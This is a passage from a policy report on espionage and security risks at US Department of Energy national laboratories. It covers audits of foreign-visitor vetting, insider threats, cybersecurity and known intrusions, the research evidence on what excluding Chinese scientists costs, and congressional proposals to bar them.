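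That percentage overstates the problem. At one site nearly every record failed, mainly because staff had left out the approver's name. The failures in background checks matter more. Of 268 visits that required an indices check, 36 had checks that were late, out of date or missing, including 11 for which nobody had run a check. Auditors also doubted whether the right person had approved 79 visits, and one site had not written 34 required security plans.

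The auditors saw no sign of unauthorised access in 2019, but earlier auditors had found some in 2008. In *Defense Daily*, Lobsenz described a foreign researcher who entered a laboratory twice outside normal hours, the month after it revoked his assignment. His badge still worked, although his background check had expired four months earlier. Nobody could explain why he had come or where he had gone on the site. At one laboratory, 14 of the 27 foreign nationals whose cases the auditors reviewed no longer needed access.

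A 2002 audit had also found incomplete records, as well as visitors from sensitive countries who were admitted before they were officially approved. DOE made corrections after 2002 and again after 2008, so the 2019 results suggest that the problem is hard to fix by reminding people of the rules. The department has since replaced its access order twice, and officials told the Inspector General in 2025 that they had improved the vetting of foreign nationals. The best test of these changes would be another audit like the one in 2019, with a separate count for red topics.

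### Insiders of any nationality

Visitor rules do not cover American employees, who were the suspects in the best-known nuclear cases. DOE set up an insider threat programme in 2014 to spot warning signs among employees, contractors and trusted visitors. More than eight years later, it had not put seven required measures in place, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023). Federal insider threat programmes have 26 minimum standards. Defense One (2023) reported that a March 2022 memo from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had already identified four that DOE did not meet.

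GAO blamed divided responsibility. The official in charge of the programme worked in DOE's security office, while the counterintelligence office analysed incidents and ran the response to them. Independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations over the years, but DOE did not formally track what it did about them.

Most of the incidents were mistakes. DOE recorded about 250 insider incidents in 2017, the latest year for which GAO had figures, according to Fox News. About 100 were serious, including some in which insiders sent classified information over unclassified systems. An engineer who does this by accident may do as much harm as one who does it for money if a hacker is already reading the unclassified system.

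DOE has made progress since. In December 2024 it issued a new order that puts the analysis centre under the programme's senior official and spells out what contractors must do. By May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations. The two still open concern tracking reviewers' findings and working out how much money and staff the programme needs. GAO closed four of the five because of what the new order requires, so those closures do not show that each laboratory now complies.

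### Better results on exports and grants

Some audits have found little wrong. In 2024, someone complained to the Inspector General's hotline that the weapons laboratories were publishing research that violated the arms export rules (ITAR). Inspectors reviewed three publications from Los Alamos and one from Livermore and did not substantiate the complaint, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025).

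All three Los Alamos articles contained information that ITAR controls. The laboratory had used an exemption for material that a Defense Department review office approves for release. NNSA officials doubted that this office had the authority to interpret ITAR and preferred to send papers to the State Department, but said they could advise the contractors but not direct them. DOE agreed to ask the State Department for an official opinion. The two laboratories sent 190 publications to the Defense Department office in a year, so the opinion affects far more than three articles. Four publications are too few to show that the laboratories' export controls work in general, and inspectors did not examine what staff tell foreign colleagues before they publish.

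DOE's office for vetting grants also did fairly well. In *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy's Pilot Vetting Process* (2026), the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that the vetting office had grown from three people in May 2023 to 17 in August 2025, and judged that it had enough staff and authority. The vetting office met counterintelligence officers weekly to discuss risky cases, but the two offices had no written agreement on who did what. DOE accepted the auditors' two recommendations. The audit came before the Genesis Mission awards of 2026, which gave the vetting office hundreds more projects to consider.

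### Computer security and AI governance

Auditors have found many more faults in computer security. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) lists 33 findings for fiscal year 2025, 13 of which repeated findings from earlier years. Auditors made 73 recommendations, and managers at two locations rejected nine of them. The office's evaluation for the previous year, *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), found that DOE had dealt with 19 of 63 older recommendations and added 79 new ones, as ExecutiveGov reported. In fiscal 2019, auditors tested 1,848 workstations and found that more than half lacked security updates that had been available for over a month, according to MeriTalk.

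Totals like these are a poor measure of danger, because one finding may concern a payroll system and another a route into unpublished research. The Inspector General keeps the details confidential to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot tell which laboratories are weakest. Repeat findings are more informative than the totals because managers already knew about those faults.

Part of the cause is the same independence that helps the laboratories recruit scientists. Some contractors still assess their systems against outdated federal requirements, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). Officials often said that Washington had given them no money to meet the new ones. Some sites take instructions on cybersecurity from their local DOE office but not from the department's chief information officer. In the Office of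 Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), the accounting firm KPMG reported that some contracts and policies were out of date and that DOE had no complete inventory of its information systems. The department accepted all 11 of KPMG's recommendations.

The Inspector General raised the same concern about AI in December 2025 and urged DOE to set up a comprehensive framework for developing and using it. An official replied that the department was writing an AI strategy that would cover security and risk management. A year later DOE was already running AI agents at its laboratories and planning a broader network of them, according to Darío Gil (Dille, 2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*). Auditors could test the controls on these agents fairly simply by asking each laboratory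 for a list of its agents and the files each can open, since a laboratory that cannot produce the list probably cannot limit what its agents pass on.

### The known intrusions

Four attacks on DOE or its laboratories are well documented in public. Only one has a public link to China.

| Date | Target | Suspected attacker | Way in | What the attacker reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | DOE, including the NNSA | Russia's foreign intelligence service | A software update from the company SolarWinds, which the hackers had secretly altered | Business networks only, according to DOE |
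| August–September 2022 | Scientists at Argonne, Brookhaven and Livermore | Cold River, a Russian group | Emails leading to fake login pages | No confirmed break-in |
| November 2023 | Idaho National Laboratory | SiegedSec, a group of politically motivated hackers | A personnel system hosted by an outside vendor | Personal data on more than 45,000 people |
| July 2025 | DOE, including the NNSA | Hackers based in China | A flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software | A very small number of systems, according to DOE |

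The evidence about who was responsible varies. In 2021 the US government formally blamed Russian intelligence for the SolarWinds attack, and in 2023 the American and British governments linked Cold River to Russia's FSB security service. SiegedSec announced its own attack. Microsoft named three groups in China that had used the SharePoint flaw, and linked two of them to the Chinese state. The flaw was used against many organisations, and Microsoft did not publicly establish which group had entered the NNSA's systems. China denied involvement.

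The Idaho laboratory also discovered an earlier intrusion in 2020. MeriTalk reported in March 2026 that the laboratory adopted "zero trust" security faster because of it. A zero-trust network checks users and devices each time they request access, even if they are already inside the network.

A list of known intrusions leaves out the ones nobody noticed. The SolarWinds hackers began sending out altered software updates in March 2020 and went undetected for about nine months, until FireEye, a private security company they had broken into, discovered them in December. DOE's statements about what attackers reached also depend on the records its systems kept, so a finding of "no evidence of theft" is much less reassuring if those records are patchy.

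Even SiegedSec's attack on Idaho National Laboratory, which had no link to a foreign government, may have helped one. The group posted the laboratory's data online, where any intelligence service could have copied it. The personnel records included salaries and bank details, which a recruiter could use to look for nuclear specialists who need money.

### What a physical gap stops

To steal files over the internet, a hacker must get malicious code into a network, send it instructions and get the data out. An isolated classified network is meant to prevent all three. If a laboratory had installed the altered SolarWinds update on such a network, the malicious code could not have contacted the hackers for instructions. This isolation is probably the main reason the known attacks reached business systems and not weapons designs.

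People can still carry information out of an isolated network, as Wen Ho Lee did with his tapes, and an infected device can bring malicious code in. Isolation also cannot protect unclassified research, which includes most of the Genesis Mission, because the scientists doing it need to share data with universities and companies.

Cloud services can either protect this work or put it at greater risk. The SharePoint flaw affected servers that organisations ran themselves but not Microsoft's cloud version, and DOE said it was little affected partly because it used the cloud widely. But intruders stole Idaho National Laboratory's personnel data from a system outside the laboratory, and a successful attack on a large cloud company could expose many laboratories at once.

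Suppliers are a harder problem because laboratories have to trust software they did not write. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed to Address the Department of Energy's Exposure to Information Technology* (2026) reports that DOE had no accurate inventory of its critical software. If hackers altered another widely used program, officials might need days to find out which sites ran it. The auditors also found that DOE did not always assess its technology purchases for risk, even when the seller had foreign owners or was under foreign influence. They did credit the department with progress. The office's *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement* (2026) reports that the department's sharing of cyber threat warnings was satisfactory.

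Stolen data can also be useful years later. A spy agency can record encrypted traffic now and keep it until a quantum computer, or some other advance, makes it readable. GAO audited 24 federal agencies and found that none had fully adopted the practices it selected for moving to encryption that resists quantum computers, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). The risk of later decryption matters more for a weapons code, which stays sensitive for decades, than for a battery result that will soon be published.

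Excluding Chinese nationals would not have stopped any of the four attacks in the table, since none is known to have involved a foreign national with access to a laboratory. It also would not prevent an American from taking a secret foreign job or emailing a classified file by mistake. However, it would reduce the number of background checks that staff could get wrong. It could also free some of those staff for other security work, but only if the laboratories kept the positions.

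### Money and people

The Office of Science spent $190 million on security in fiscal year 2025 and received the same amount for 2026, a small cut after inflation. The $190 million is a little over 2 per cent of its budget and covers its ten laboratories and three other federal sites, but not the NNSA laboratories. It has requested $202.5 million for 2027, according to the office's *Safeguards and Security*.

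| Purpose | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $82.5 million | $89.1 million |
| Guards | $57.4 million | $59.6 million |
| Alarms, fences and other security systems | $20.7 million | $21.0 million |
| Clearances and vetting, including foreign visitors | $10.7 million | $11.1 million |
| Everything else | $18.7 million | $21.6 million |

Cybersecurity gets the largest share, which seems right given how the known intrusions happened. The money pays for about 170 specialists, an average of 13 per site, who protect the systems of more than 94,000 employees, users and guests.

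The vetting budget looks much tighter. It would rise by $438,000, or 4 per cent, an increase that has to cover both inflation and checks on everyone who asks to use the American Science Cloud. The DOE Office of Science warns that the large number of foreign visitors could slow investigations and worsen insider threats. Congress could spend several times as much on vetting with little effect on the total, and doing so would be a cheap way to deal with the late and missing checks that auditors keep finding.

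Staff cuts have mostly affected federal employees. More than 3,500 of DOE's 15,705 federal employees left in 2025, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. GAO found that the NNSA lost 236 of its 1,991 federal staff between early fiscal 2025 and early 2026. The NNSA's federal staff oversee about 70,000 contractor employees, so the ratio has risen from about 35 contractor employees per federal employee to about 40. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that GAO also found the cuts had reduced oversight of the security of nuclear material.

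These totals do not separate counterintelligence officers or access reviewers from accountants, so the effect on espionage is uncertain. The guards and network specialists at the laboratories mostly work for contractors and may not have been affected. But federal officials in the local offices decide difficult access requests and check whether contractors have fixed the problems auditors found.

DOE is also giving the contractors more freedom. In August 2026 it announced changes to its operating rules for the laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presents them as modernisation. The department revised 46 directives and cancelled four, according to a November letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The signatories asked the Inspector General to find out whether the changes weaken federal oversight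 and whether contractors helped to write them. They were concerned mainly with worker safety and cost, and did not mention espionage. Fewer procedures could give a small federal staff more time for serious risks, but the signatories feared DOE would lose the standard data it uses to spot problems early.

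## What studies show about the cost of excluding foreign scientists

A ban on Chinese nationals would reduce the number of people who could take information out of the laboratories, but the laboratories would also lose the work of the researchers they excluded. How much they would lose depends mainly on how easily they could replace those researchers and how many others the ban would scare away.

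### How much depends on scientists from China

Four laboratory directors gave Congress rough numbers of foreign staff in February 2025, two months before the ban at the weapons laboratories took effect. *DOE National Labs Describe Impacts from Trump Orders* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Livermore had about 60 Chinese citizens without permanent residency, well under 1 per cent of its staff of about 10,000. Argonne, a smaller laboratory that does mostly open science, had almost 1,000 foreign nationals, a few hundred of them Chinese. The same ban would therefore affect a laboratory like Argonne much more than it affected Livermore.

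Geraldine Richmond told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that foreign-born workers make up 19 per cent of the country's scientific and technical workforce, but a much larger share of those with doctorates. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Caught in the Crossfire* that students from China earned 17 per cent of all American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020. Richmond said that 88 per cent of such graduates were still in the country after five years and 81 per cent after ten.

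The dependence is even greater in AI. In 2019, 27 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, and by 2022 the figure was 38 per cent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Both figures come from the Paulson Institute, a think tank that sampled authors at NeurIPS, a major AI conference.

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) later traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who came from China and worked in the United States. They found that 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three had gone to other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, so few if any worked mainly at a national laboratory.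 Barring Chinese nationals from the laboratories would not directly remove these people from American AI, although some of the professors may use DOE's computers or grants.

Sheehan and Zhuang were more worried about new arrivals. Between 2019 and 2022, the American share of leading authors at the conference fell from 59 to 42 per cent, while China's rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Multiplying the published shares suggests that researchers from China working in the United States made up about 16 per cent of all leading authors in both years. The United States was still attracting many of them, but the number working elsewhere, mostly in China, had grown much faster. As a result, the proportion of leading researchers from China who worked in the United States fell from 56 per cent to about a third.

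### What happened after earlier crackdowns

From 2018, the Justice Department's China Initiative and separate investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, put scientists with Chinese ties under new scrutiny. Xie and colleagues surveyed scientists of Chinese origin about it. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured what life scientists published afterwards. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) followed grants and careers across science and engineering.

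| Study | People studied | Comparison group | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 1,304 university researchers of Chinese origin | None | 42% feared doing research; 61% had thought of leaving the country; 45% of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying |
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 life scientists who had published with colleagues in China | 78,086 who had published with colleagues in other countries | About 2% fewer biomedical papers and 10% fewer citations |
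| Li and colleagues | 6,926 scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 similar scientists with partners elsewhere | 17.5% less federal funding a year; 92% still publishing at the end of 2021, against 95% |

The survey is the weakest evidence about cause. It ran from December 2021 to March 2022 on behalf of a group that scientists had founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, and people who felt strongly were probably more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues warned that the likely biases would exaggerate the harm. Two earlier surveys had produced similar results, but all three date from 2021 or later, so they give no baseline from before the China Initiative. The survey also left out scientists of other origins, which matters because thoughts of leaving can be common for other reasons. In March 2025 the journal *Nature* polled more than 1,600 researchers in the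 United States, and about 75 per cent said they were considering leaving, according to *China in Transition*, a column from the Japanese research institute RIETI.

Of the 445 survey respondents who meant to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. DOE's new questionnaire requires applicants from countries of risk to list every co-author and ten years of jobs. This could deter some honest people, though nobody seems to have tested it.

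Jia and colleagues used a much better design. Citation counts fell for everyone after 2018 because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. On a logarithmic scale, they fell by 0.96 for scientists with Chinese ties and by 0.87 for the others. The difference of 0.09, or about 9 per cent, is the simplest estimate of the effect, and adjusting for the scientists' ethnicity and earlier output raises it slightly.

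This method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the investigations. Their similar trends until 2018 support that assumption. The main reason to doubt it is the pandemic, because China's long border closure did the most harm to scientists with collaborators there. But the gap between the groups opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and was wider in fields that relied more on NIH money. Political pressure is therefore a likely cause, although the study cannot separate the effects of the NIH investigations from those of the China Initiative, because both began in 2018.

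Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers lost citations because they were worse or because other scientists had become less willing to cite them. In 12 interviews, some scientists said they had lost access to equipment in China or to good students, and two had lost their NIH funding for several years.

The study measured the effect of losing cooperation with China rather than of excluding scientists. Most of the affected scientists kept their jobs and laboratories, and fewer than three in ten were of Asian heritage, judging by their surnames. China seems to have lost too, since the fields that suffered most in the United States also grew more slowly in China. These were mostly medical fields with little connection to weapons, which weakens any argument by supporters of restrictions that China's loss was a success.

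Li and colleagues covered fields closer to DOE's. Many scientists with Chinese ties changed topics after 2019, which generally protected their funding, but not in particle physics, nanotechnology, electronics and other fields that unusually many scientists had left. The laboratories work in all these fields. However, a drop in funding could mean that agencies rejected more proposals or that scientists submitted fewer. Li and colleagues are also too confident in attributing the gap after 2019 to political tension, because the pandemic affected the same people at nearly the same time.

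### Did sensitive research suffer most?

Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that China's research collaboration with other countries fell less in fields with military uses than in other fields. From 2018 onwards, the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, physics and similar fields, and by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing and other fields of little military interest. If security policy were causing the decline, the share should have fallen fastest in the fields with military uses. It fell in every field partly because Chinese scientists were writing many more papers without foreign co-authors.

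Wagner made no claim about cause but concluded that scientists keep their most valuable partnerships despite political obstacles. That may be right, but these figures count co-authors from every foreign country. If a Chinese computer scientist replaced a partner in Illinois with one in Germany, the share would stay the same even though the United States had lost the partnership.

A preliminary comparison of several thousand computer science papers found that authors in China had begun using fewer security-related words in titles and abstracts, while such words became more common worldwide. Some authors may have changed topics, but others may have described the same research more cautiously. If so, pressure from Washington has made sensitive work harder for DOE's reviewers to recognise.

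### What the laboratories have reported

The best direct evidence should come from the three NNSA laboratories, which have excluded most citizens of four countries since April 2025. Two months earlier, Los Alamos had about 100 citizens of those countries, and its director, Thom Mason, told Congress that the number was already falling. Livermore had 60, bringing the total at the two laboratories to about 160. Some may have left or become permanent residents before the deadline. The rest lost access, except for the three people with waivers whom Ison mentioned.

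Richmond told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that she thought the laboratories would have to dismiss "close to a thousand or something like that". Judging by the directors' figures, this looks much too high, unless Sandia had several hundred people to dismiss or she was including outside users. Los Alamos National Laboratory also announced, in its *Communication to the LANSCE User Community*, that it would withdraw physical and computer access to its neutron facility from already approved outside users who were citizens of the four countries.

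The number of people removed doesn't measure how much research was lost, because some people are harder to replace than others. When a Chinese physicist loses time on a neutron beam, another applicant can usually take it, so the loss is only the difference in value between the two experiments. If a group loses the one person who understands its software, the damage could be far greater. There seem to be no public figures for how many experiments were cancelled, how many posts were left vacant, or how long those posts took to fill.

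At the Senate hearing, Senator Angus King asked whether a complete ban would deprive the country of useful breakthroughs. Paul Dabbar answered that the default should be exclusion, with waivers available. Richmond offered to send the committee examples of Chinese researchers' contributions, but neither Richmond nor Dabbar gave a figure for what would be lost.

The rules also cause delays, even for people they allow in. Berkeley Lab has told its staff that people from any country on DOE's sensitive list need the department's approval before they can visit or start a job. A good candidate with an offer from a company may not wait, but it would be hard to tell whether the lab lost that person because of the delay or because the company paid more.

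### The three-year limit at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency known for its work on precise measurement and quantum physics, tried a different kind of restriction. In February 2026, the Colorado news site Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) reported that NIST planned to limit foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to three years. The limit applied retroactively, so some had already reached it.

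NIST planned to begin its restrictions on non-US citizens in March with people from China, Russia, Iran and three other countries, and to finish by the end of the year with Canadians, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders. Scientists there understood that the restrictions would apply even to permanent residents, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). The restrictions were therefore much broader than the ban at the weapons laboratories, both in the countries they covered and in their treatment of permanent residents.

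The agency told The Colorado Sun that it had always meant its programme for foreign associates to support short-term collaboration. There was also an earlier case behind the concern. Dabbar told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that a Chinese national had used a job at a DOE laboratory to get into an important quantum project at NIST in Colorado, and that DOE had to warn the Commerce Department.

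A doctorate often takes five years or more, so House Science Committee Democrats (2026) complained that the limit would prevent any foreign student from finishing one at NIST. The universities of Colorado and Maryland had 33 international students there. Estimates of the total number of people affected ran into the hundreds, and some group leaders expected to lose eight or more people. One student said an experiment that a foreign colleague had spent years building might now sit idle for months or be taken apart. Senior managers reportedly told scientists to hire an American for any important role, have the foreigner train the replacement, and then let the foreigner go.

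These accounts were predictions, mostly from anonymous scientists who opposed the policy. Within weeks managers had begun to back away from it. Boulder Reporting Lab later reported that the March deadline no longer applied, although NIST had not restored the contracts it had already shortened. The limit's effect on NIST's research would also be hard to isolate, because 420 employees had left the year before for other reasons.

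The clearest harm came from how NIST introduced the rule. Scientists heard about it through rumours, had nothing in writing and could not plan. One American graduate student predicted that even US citizens would become harder to recruit. The ban at the weapons laboratories was stricter for Chinese citizens, but Congress published it about four months before it took effect and stated the exemptions. A broader ban at DOE would probably do less damage if Congress gave similar notice, especially if students could finish their degrees.

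### Skills that go home

Supporters of a ban cite scientists who return to China as evidence that the United States trains its competitors. Opponents point to the same scientists to argue that hostile treatment drives people away. Both can be right, and the numbers alone don't show which effect is larger.

Xie and colleagues used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to estimate how many scientists of Chinese origin moved back to China each year. By 2018, the number of junior scientists returning was four to five times its average for 2005 to 2010. The increase then sped up in most fields. Rising Chinese salaries and research budgets can explain much of the earlier growth, so only the later acceleration might be due to the China Initiative. Part of that acceleration also overlaps with the pandemic. The total number who returned was very small compared with the number who stayed.

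*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) takes a more alarming view of computer science. Of 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, about half had started in or after 2018, which the study treats as a sign that older colleagues had been leaving. But it also reports that the group grew by about 10 per cent a year. A group growing at that rate doubles in just over seven years, so about half the professors would have started recently even if nobody had left.

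A few departures can matter more than the totals suggest. Of the ten AI researchers in Carnegie's sample who went to China, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI, whose open models many American start-ups now use. This does not show that he took anything secret, and a ban at the national laboratories would not have stopped him from studying at Carnegie Mellon.

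At the Senate hearing, Senator Bill Cassidy raised an older case, evidently that of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who lost his security clearance in 1950, went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. Qian's career shows how badly excluding a scientist can turn out, but it is one extraordinary case. It also suggests that removing an experienced scientist is riskier than never hiring one, because he already has knowledge to take with him. A ban on new applicants only would avoid part of that risk, but it would prolong the laboratories' current exposure to espionage.

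### Could Americans fill the places?

DOE hopes that Americans will replace the excluded foreign scientists. Ison told Congress that training more American scientists was the best long-term strategy. But a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not be ready for a laboratory job until 2032 or later, and in AI the laboratories compete with companies that pay far more. In the short term, cuts to research budgets may have left more qualified Americans looking for work, which would make replacement easier than it was a few years ago.

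The weapons laboratories probably need fewer replacements than universities would. Foreign nationals could not see classified information there even before the ban, so removing them should have had little direct effect on warhead work. It may have done more harm to the open research that helps those laboratories attract staff. Studies of university scientists are a better guide to Argonne or Berkeley, but they measured falls in citations and funding among people who mostly kept their positions. It is reasonable to infer that a laboratory loses research when it removes its Chinese staff, and that some applicants from other countries then decide not to come, but nobody has measured either effect.

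Suppose a ban removed 200 researchers from a laboratory, and after a year the laboratory replaced 150 of them with equally good people. It would lose 200 researcher-years in the first year and 50 in each later year until it filled the remaining posts. If it instead replaced all 200 after three months, it would lose 50 researcher-years. The loss depends on how many researchers the laboratory can replace and how quickly, which could be estimated from hiring records that DOE's contractors already have.

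The 2025 ban also makes a proper study possible. Researchers could match groups doing open science at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia with similar groups at laboratories that were allowed to keep their Chinese staff, and compare their papers, software and hiring before and after April 2025. The effects on publications may take another year or two to appear, but vacancies and delayed projects should already be visible.

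## The dispute over barring Chinese nationals

Congress is considering a ban on Chinese nationals at all 17 laboratories, although no one has measured the drawbacks of the ban at three of them. Supporters want DOE to refuse them unless there is a good reason to admit them. Opponents want the department to keep deciding case by case and concentrate on the most sensitive work.

### What each proposal would do

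The most detailed proposal is the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act. Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton introduced it in March 2025, and Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version in August 2026. A July draft of the House version, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from every national laboratory, with an exemption for permanent residents. The ban would cover visits of any length as well as access to a laboratory's information or technology, so a Chinese student in Ohio who has never visited a laboratory could lose a remote account on its computer.

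The Secretary of Energy could waive the ban for an individual by certifying that the benefits to the United States outweigh the security and economic risks. Under the draft, the Secretary would have to consult DOE's intelligence director and one of four senior FBI officials, but could overrule them. Harrigan described the waiver differently, telling the Washington Free Beacon that the act would preserve access "when our own counterintelligence professionals determine it serves the national interest".

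The draft has a looser rule for notifying Congress of waivers than the existing ban at the NNSA laboratories. Congress would hear about a waiver up to 30 days after the Secretary issued it, whereas DOE must now notify Congress at least 30 days before the person enters a weapons laboratory. The draft is stricter in other ways. It has no exemption for international inspectors or treaty exchanges, and it would take effect on the day it became law, even for people whom a laboratory had already approved, whereas the weapons laboratories had about four months to prepare for the existing ban.

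Waivers would probably be rare, because each needs the attention of very senior officials. If DOE wanted to grant 500 a year, the Secretary would have to sign about two every working day. Waivers might exempt a few prominent scientists, but hardly anyone who comes for three days to use an X-ray beam.

Paul Dabbar gave the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources two versions of his own plan in February 2025. In the first, DOE could act alone by letting only the under secretaries approve hiring, visits or meetings involving nationals of countries of risk. In the second, Congress could extend the NNSA ban to all the laboratories and allow waivers. DOE's new access order goes partway towards the first version, but only for red topics.

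The House intelligence bill would instead attach a condition to funding. According to the House Intelligence Committee (2026), the laboratories could receive no money from the National Intelligence Program unless they "deny entry" to people from countries of concern, such as China, Russia and Iran. ExecutiveGov (2026) described the condition more mildly, as a requirement to "restrict access". The difference matters because the laboratories already restrict access. If the condition does mean a ban and applies to each laboratory separately, a laboratory with little intelligence work could give up the money and keep its Chinese staff.

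In January 2026, a group of Republican senators led by Cotton asked DOE to impose a ban itself. They wanted no Chinese national to have access to "any national laboratory site, information, or technology", according to their letter as quoted in The Washington Times.

| | GATE Act (House draft) | Dabbar's default ban | House intelligence bill | January 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Law | Law, or a DOE order | Condition on funding | DOE policy |
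| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba | Adversary nations | Countries of concern, including China, Russia and Iran | China |
| Permanent residents | Exempt | Exempt, if the ban copies the NNSA one | Committee's summary mentions no exemption | No exemption in the quoted request |
| Waivers | Yes | Yes | Committee's summary mentions none | None in the quoted request |

### Where the bills stand

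A ban at all the laboratories has come close to passing before. Lee told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that the Senate Intelligence Committee had approved one by 17 votes to 0 in its bill for fiscal 2025, and that the energy committee's previous chairman had then kept it out of the defence act. If the vote was on the whole bill, as is usual, some of the 17 senators may have cared little about the ban.

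The GATE Act has made less progress. Lee's office says Democrats on the energy committee are blocking it, but does not explain how they can do so when Lee chairs the committee. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors for the House bill and no action since its introduction on 13 August. The Washington Free Beacon had expected the act to attract broad bipartisan support.

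The funding condition got further. The House Intelligence Committee approved its bill on 20 July 2026, by voice vote according to the tracking site BillTrack50 (2026). The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the Senate's bill section by section, and none of the sections bars anyone from the laboratories. This is surprising because Cotton, who chairs the committee, promised in 2025 to bring the ban back there.

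Instead, the senators proposed changing the law on stolen secrets. One section would treat any enterprise based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as an instrument of a foreign government in economic espionage cases. That might have changed the result for Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose espionage convictions failed because prosecutors could not prove that he meant to help the Chinese government. Another section would make it a crime to send trade secrets abroad without authorisation. The committee also asked for an audit of how well intelligence agencies help vet Chinese applicants for student and research visas.

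On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The House published its own version the same day, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The intelligence bill is now one of nine divisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That division may not contain the funding condition, because the Senate committee's bill had no equivalent and the negotiators could have dropped it.

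The defence bill would also extend a limit on Pentagon money for fundamental research with certain academic institutions. That kind of rule is based on where a partner works, whereas the GATE Act is based on citizenship.

### The case for a ban

The best argument for a ban is that laboratory directors may favor admitting a researcher when they are busy or unsure. Directors are usually scientists, as Cotton pointed out, and they compete with one another for talent and prestige. They see the benefit of a gifted postdoctoral researcher every day. If that researcher passes something to China, the harm may appear years later in a Chinese weapon, and nobody may ever trace it to the laboratory.

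Under the present system, therefore, the people who benefit from an approval have much of the influence over whether it is granted. Dabbar said that when he ran DOE's science programmes, approvals for Chinese researchers required a decision at his level, and that officials later delegated many of these decisions to the laboratories. Delegation is convenient, but it means that hundreds of people must apply a strict policy rigorously for it to work.

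DOE also has limited staff for vetting. In their January letter, the senators warned that the number of Chinese applicants could overwhelm the department's screeners, and that screening would not reliably identify the Communist Party's 98 million members. Auditors have repeatedly found late or missing checks, which supports the first point. Applicants whose reviewers run out of time tend to get in when access is normally granted, which would not happen if it were normally denied.

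Supporters also say that a ban would do less harm than critics fear. Cotton told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that he was not talking about naturalised citizens or permanent residents. The GATE Act would not affect the many Chinese-born scientists who have settled in the United States, and someone irreplaceable could get a waiver. Dabbar praised the immigrants who had become laboratory directors, but the four he had in mind came from countries such as Britain, Canada and Germany.

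### The case against

DOE argues that a general ban would misdirect effort. In July 2026 Ison told Congress that controls should be tightest "where the risk is demonstrably highest", and warned against "undifferentiated, blanket prohibitions". The department wants better software to spot anomalies in applicants' disclosures, and wants agencies to share their findings so that someone rejected by one cannot simply apply to another. It is also reviewing its own organisation in response to the House committee's study of joint papers, but gave no date for finishing the review.

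Democrats on the energy committee did not defend unrestricted access either. Martin Heinrich wanted DOE to explain how it was carrying out the ban at the weapons laboratories before Congress wrote another. Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted a policy between total exclusion and indifference, and thought universities might be riskier than the laboratories because they have no counterintelligence officers. John Hickenlooper said foreign students had added a great deal to his graduate programme in earth science. He also wanted better science teaching in American schools, since universities take foreign students partly because there are too few qualified Americans.

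Scientists' main objection is that a ban would cover work that nobody intends to keep secret. Geraldine Richmond told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that she feared restrictions on "truly open science", meaning joint research whose results the partners will publish anyway. She also worried that a rival could easily recruit the people the laboratories dismissed, a problem that the GATE Act would create as soon as it took effect.

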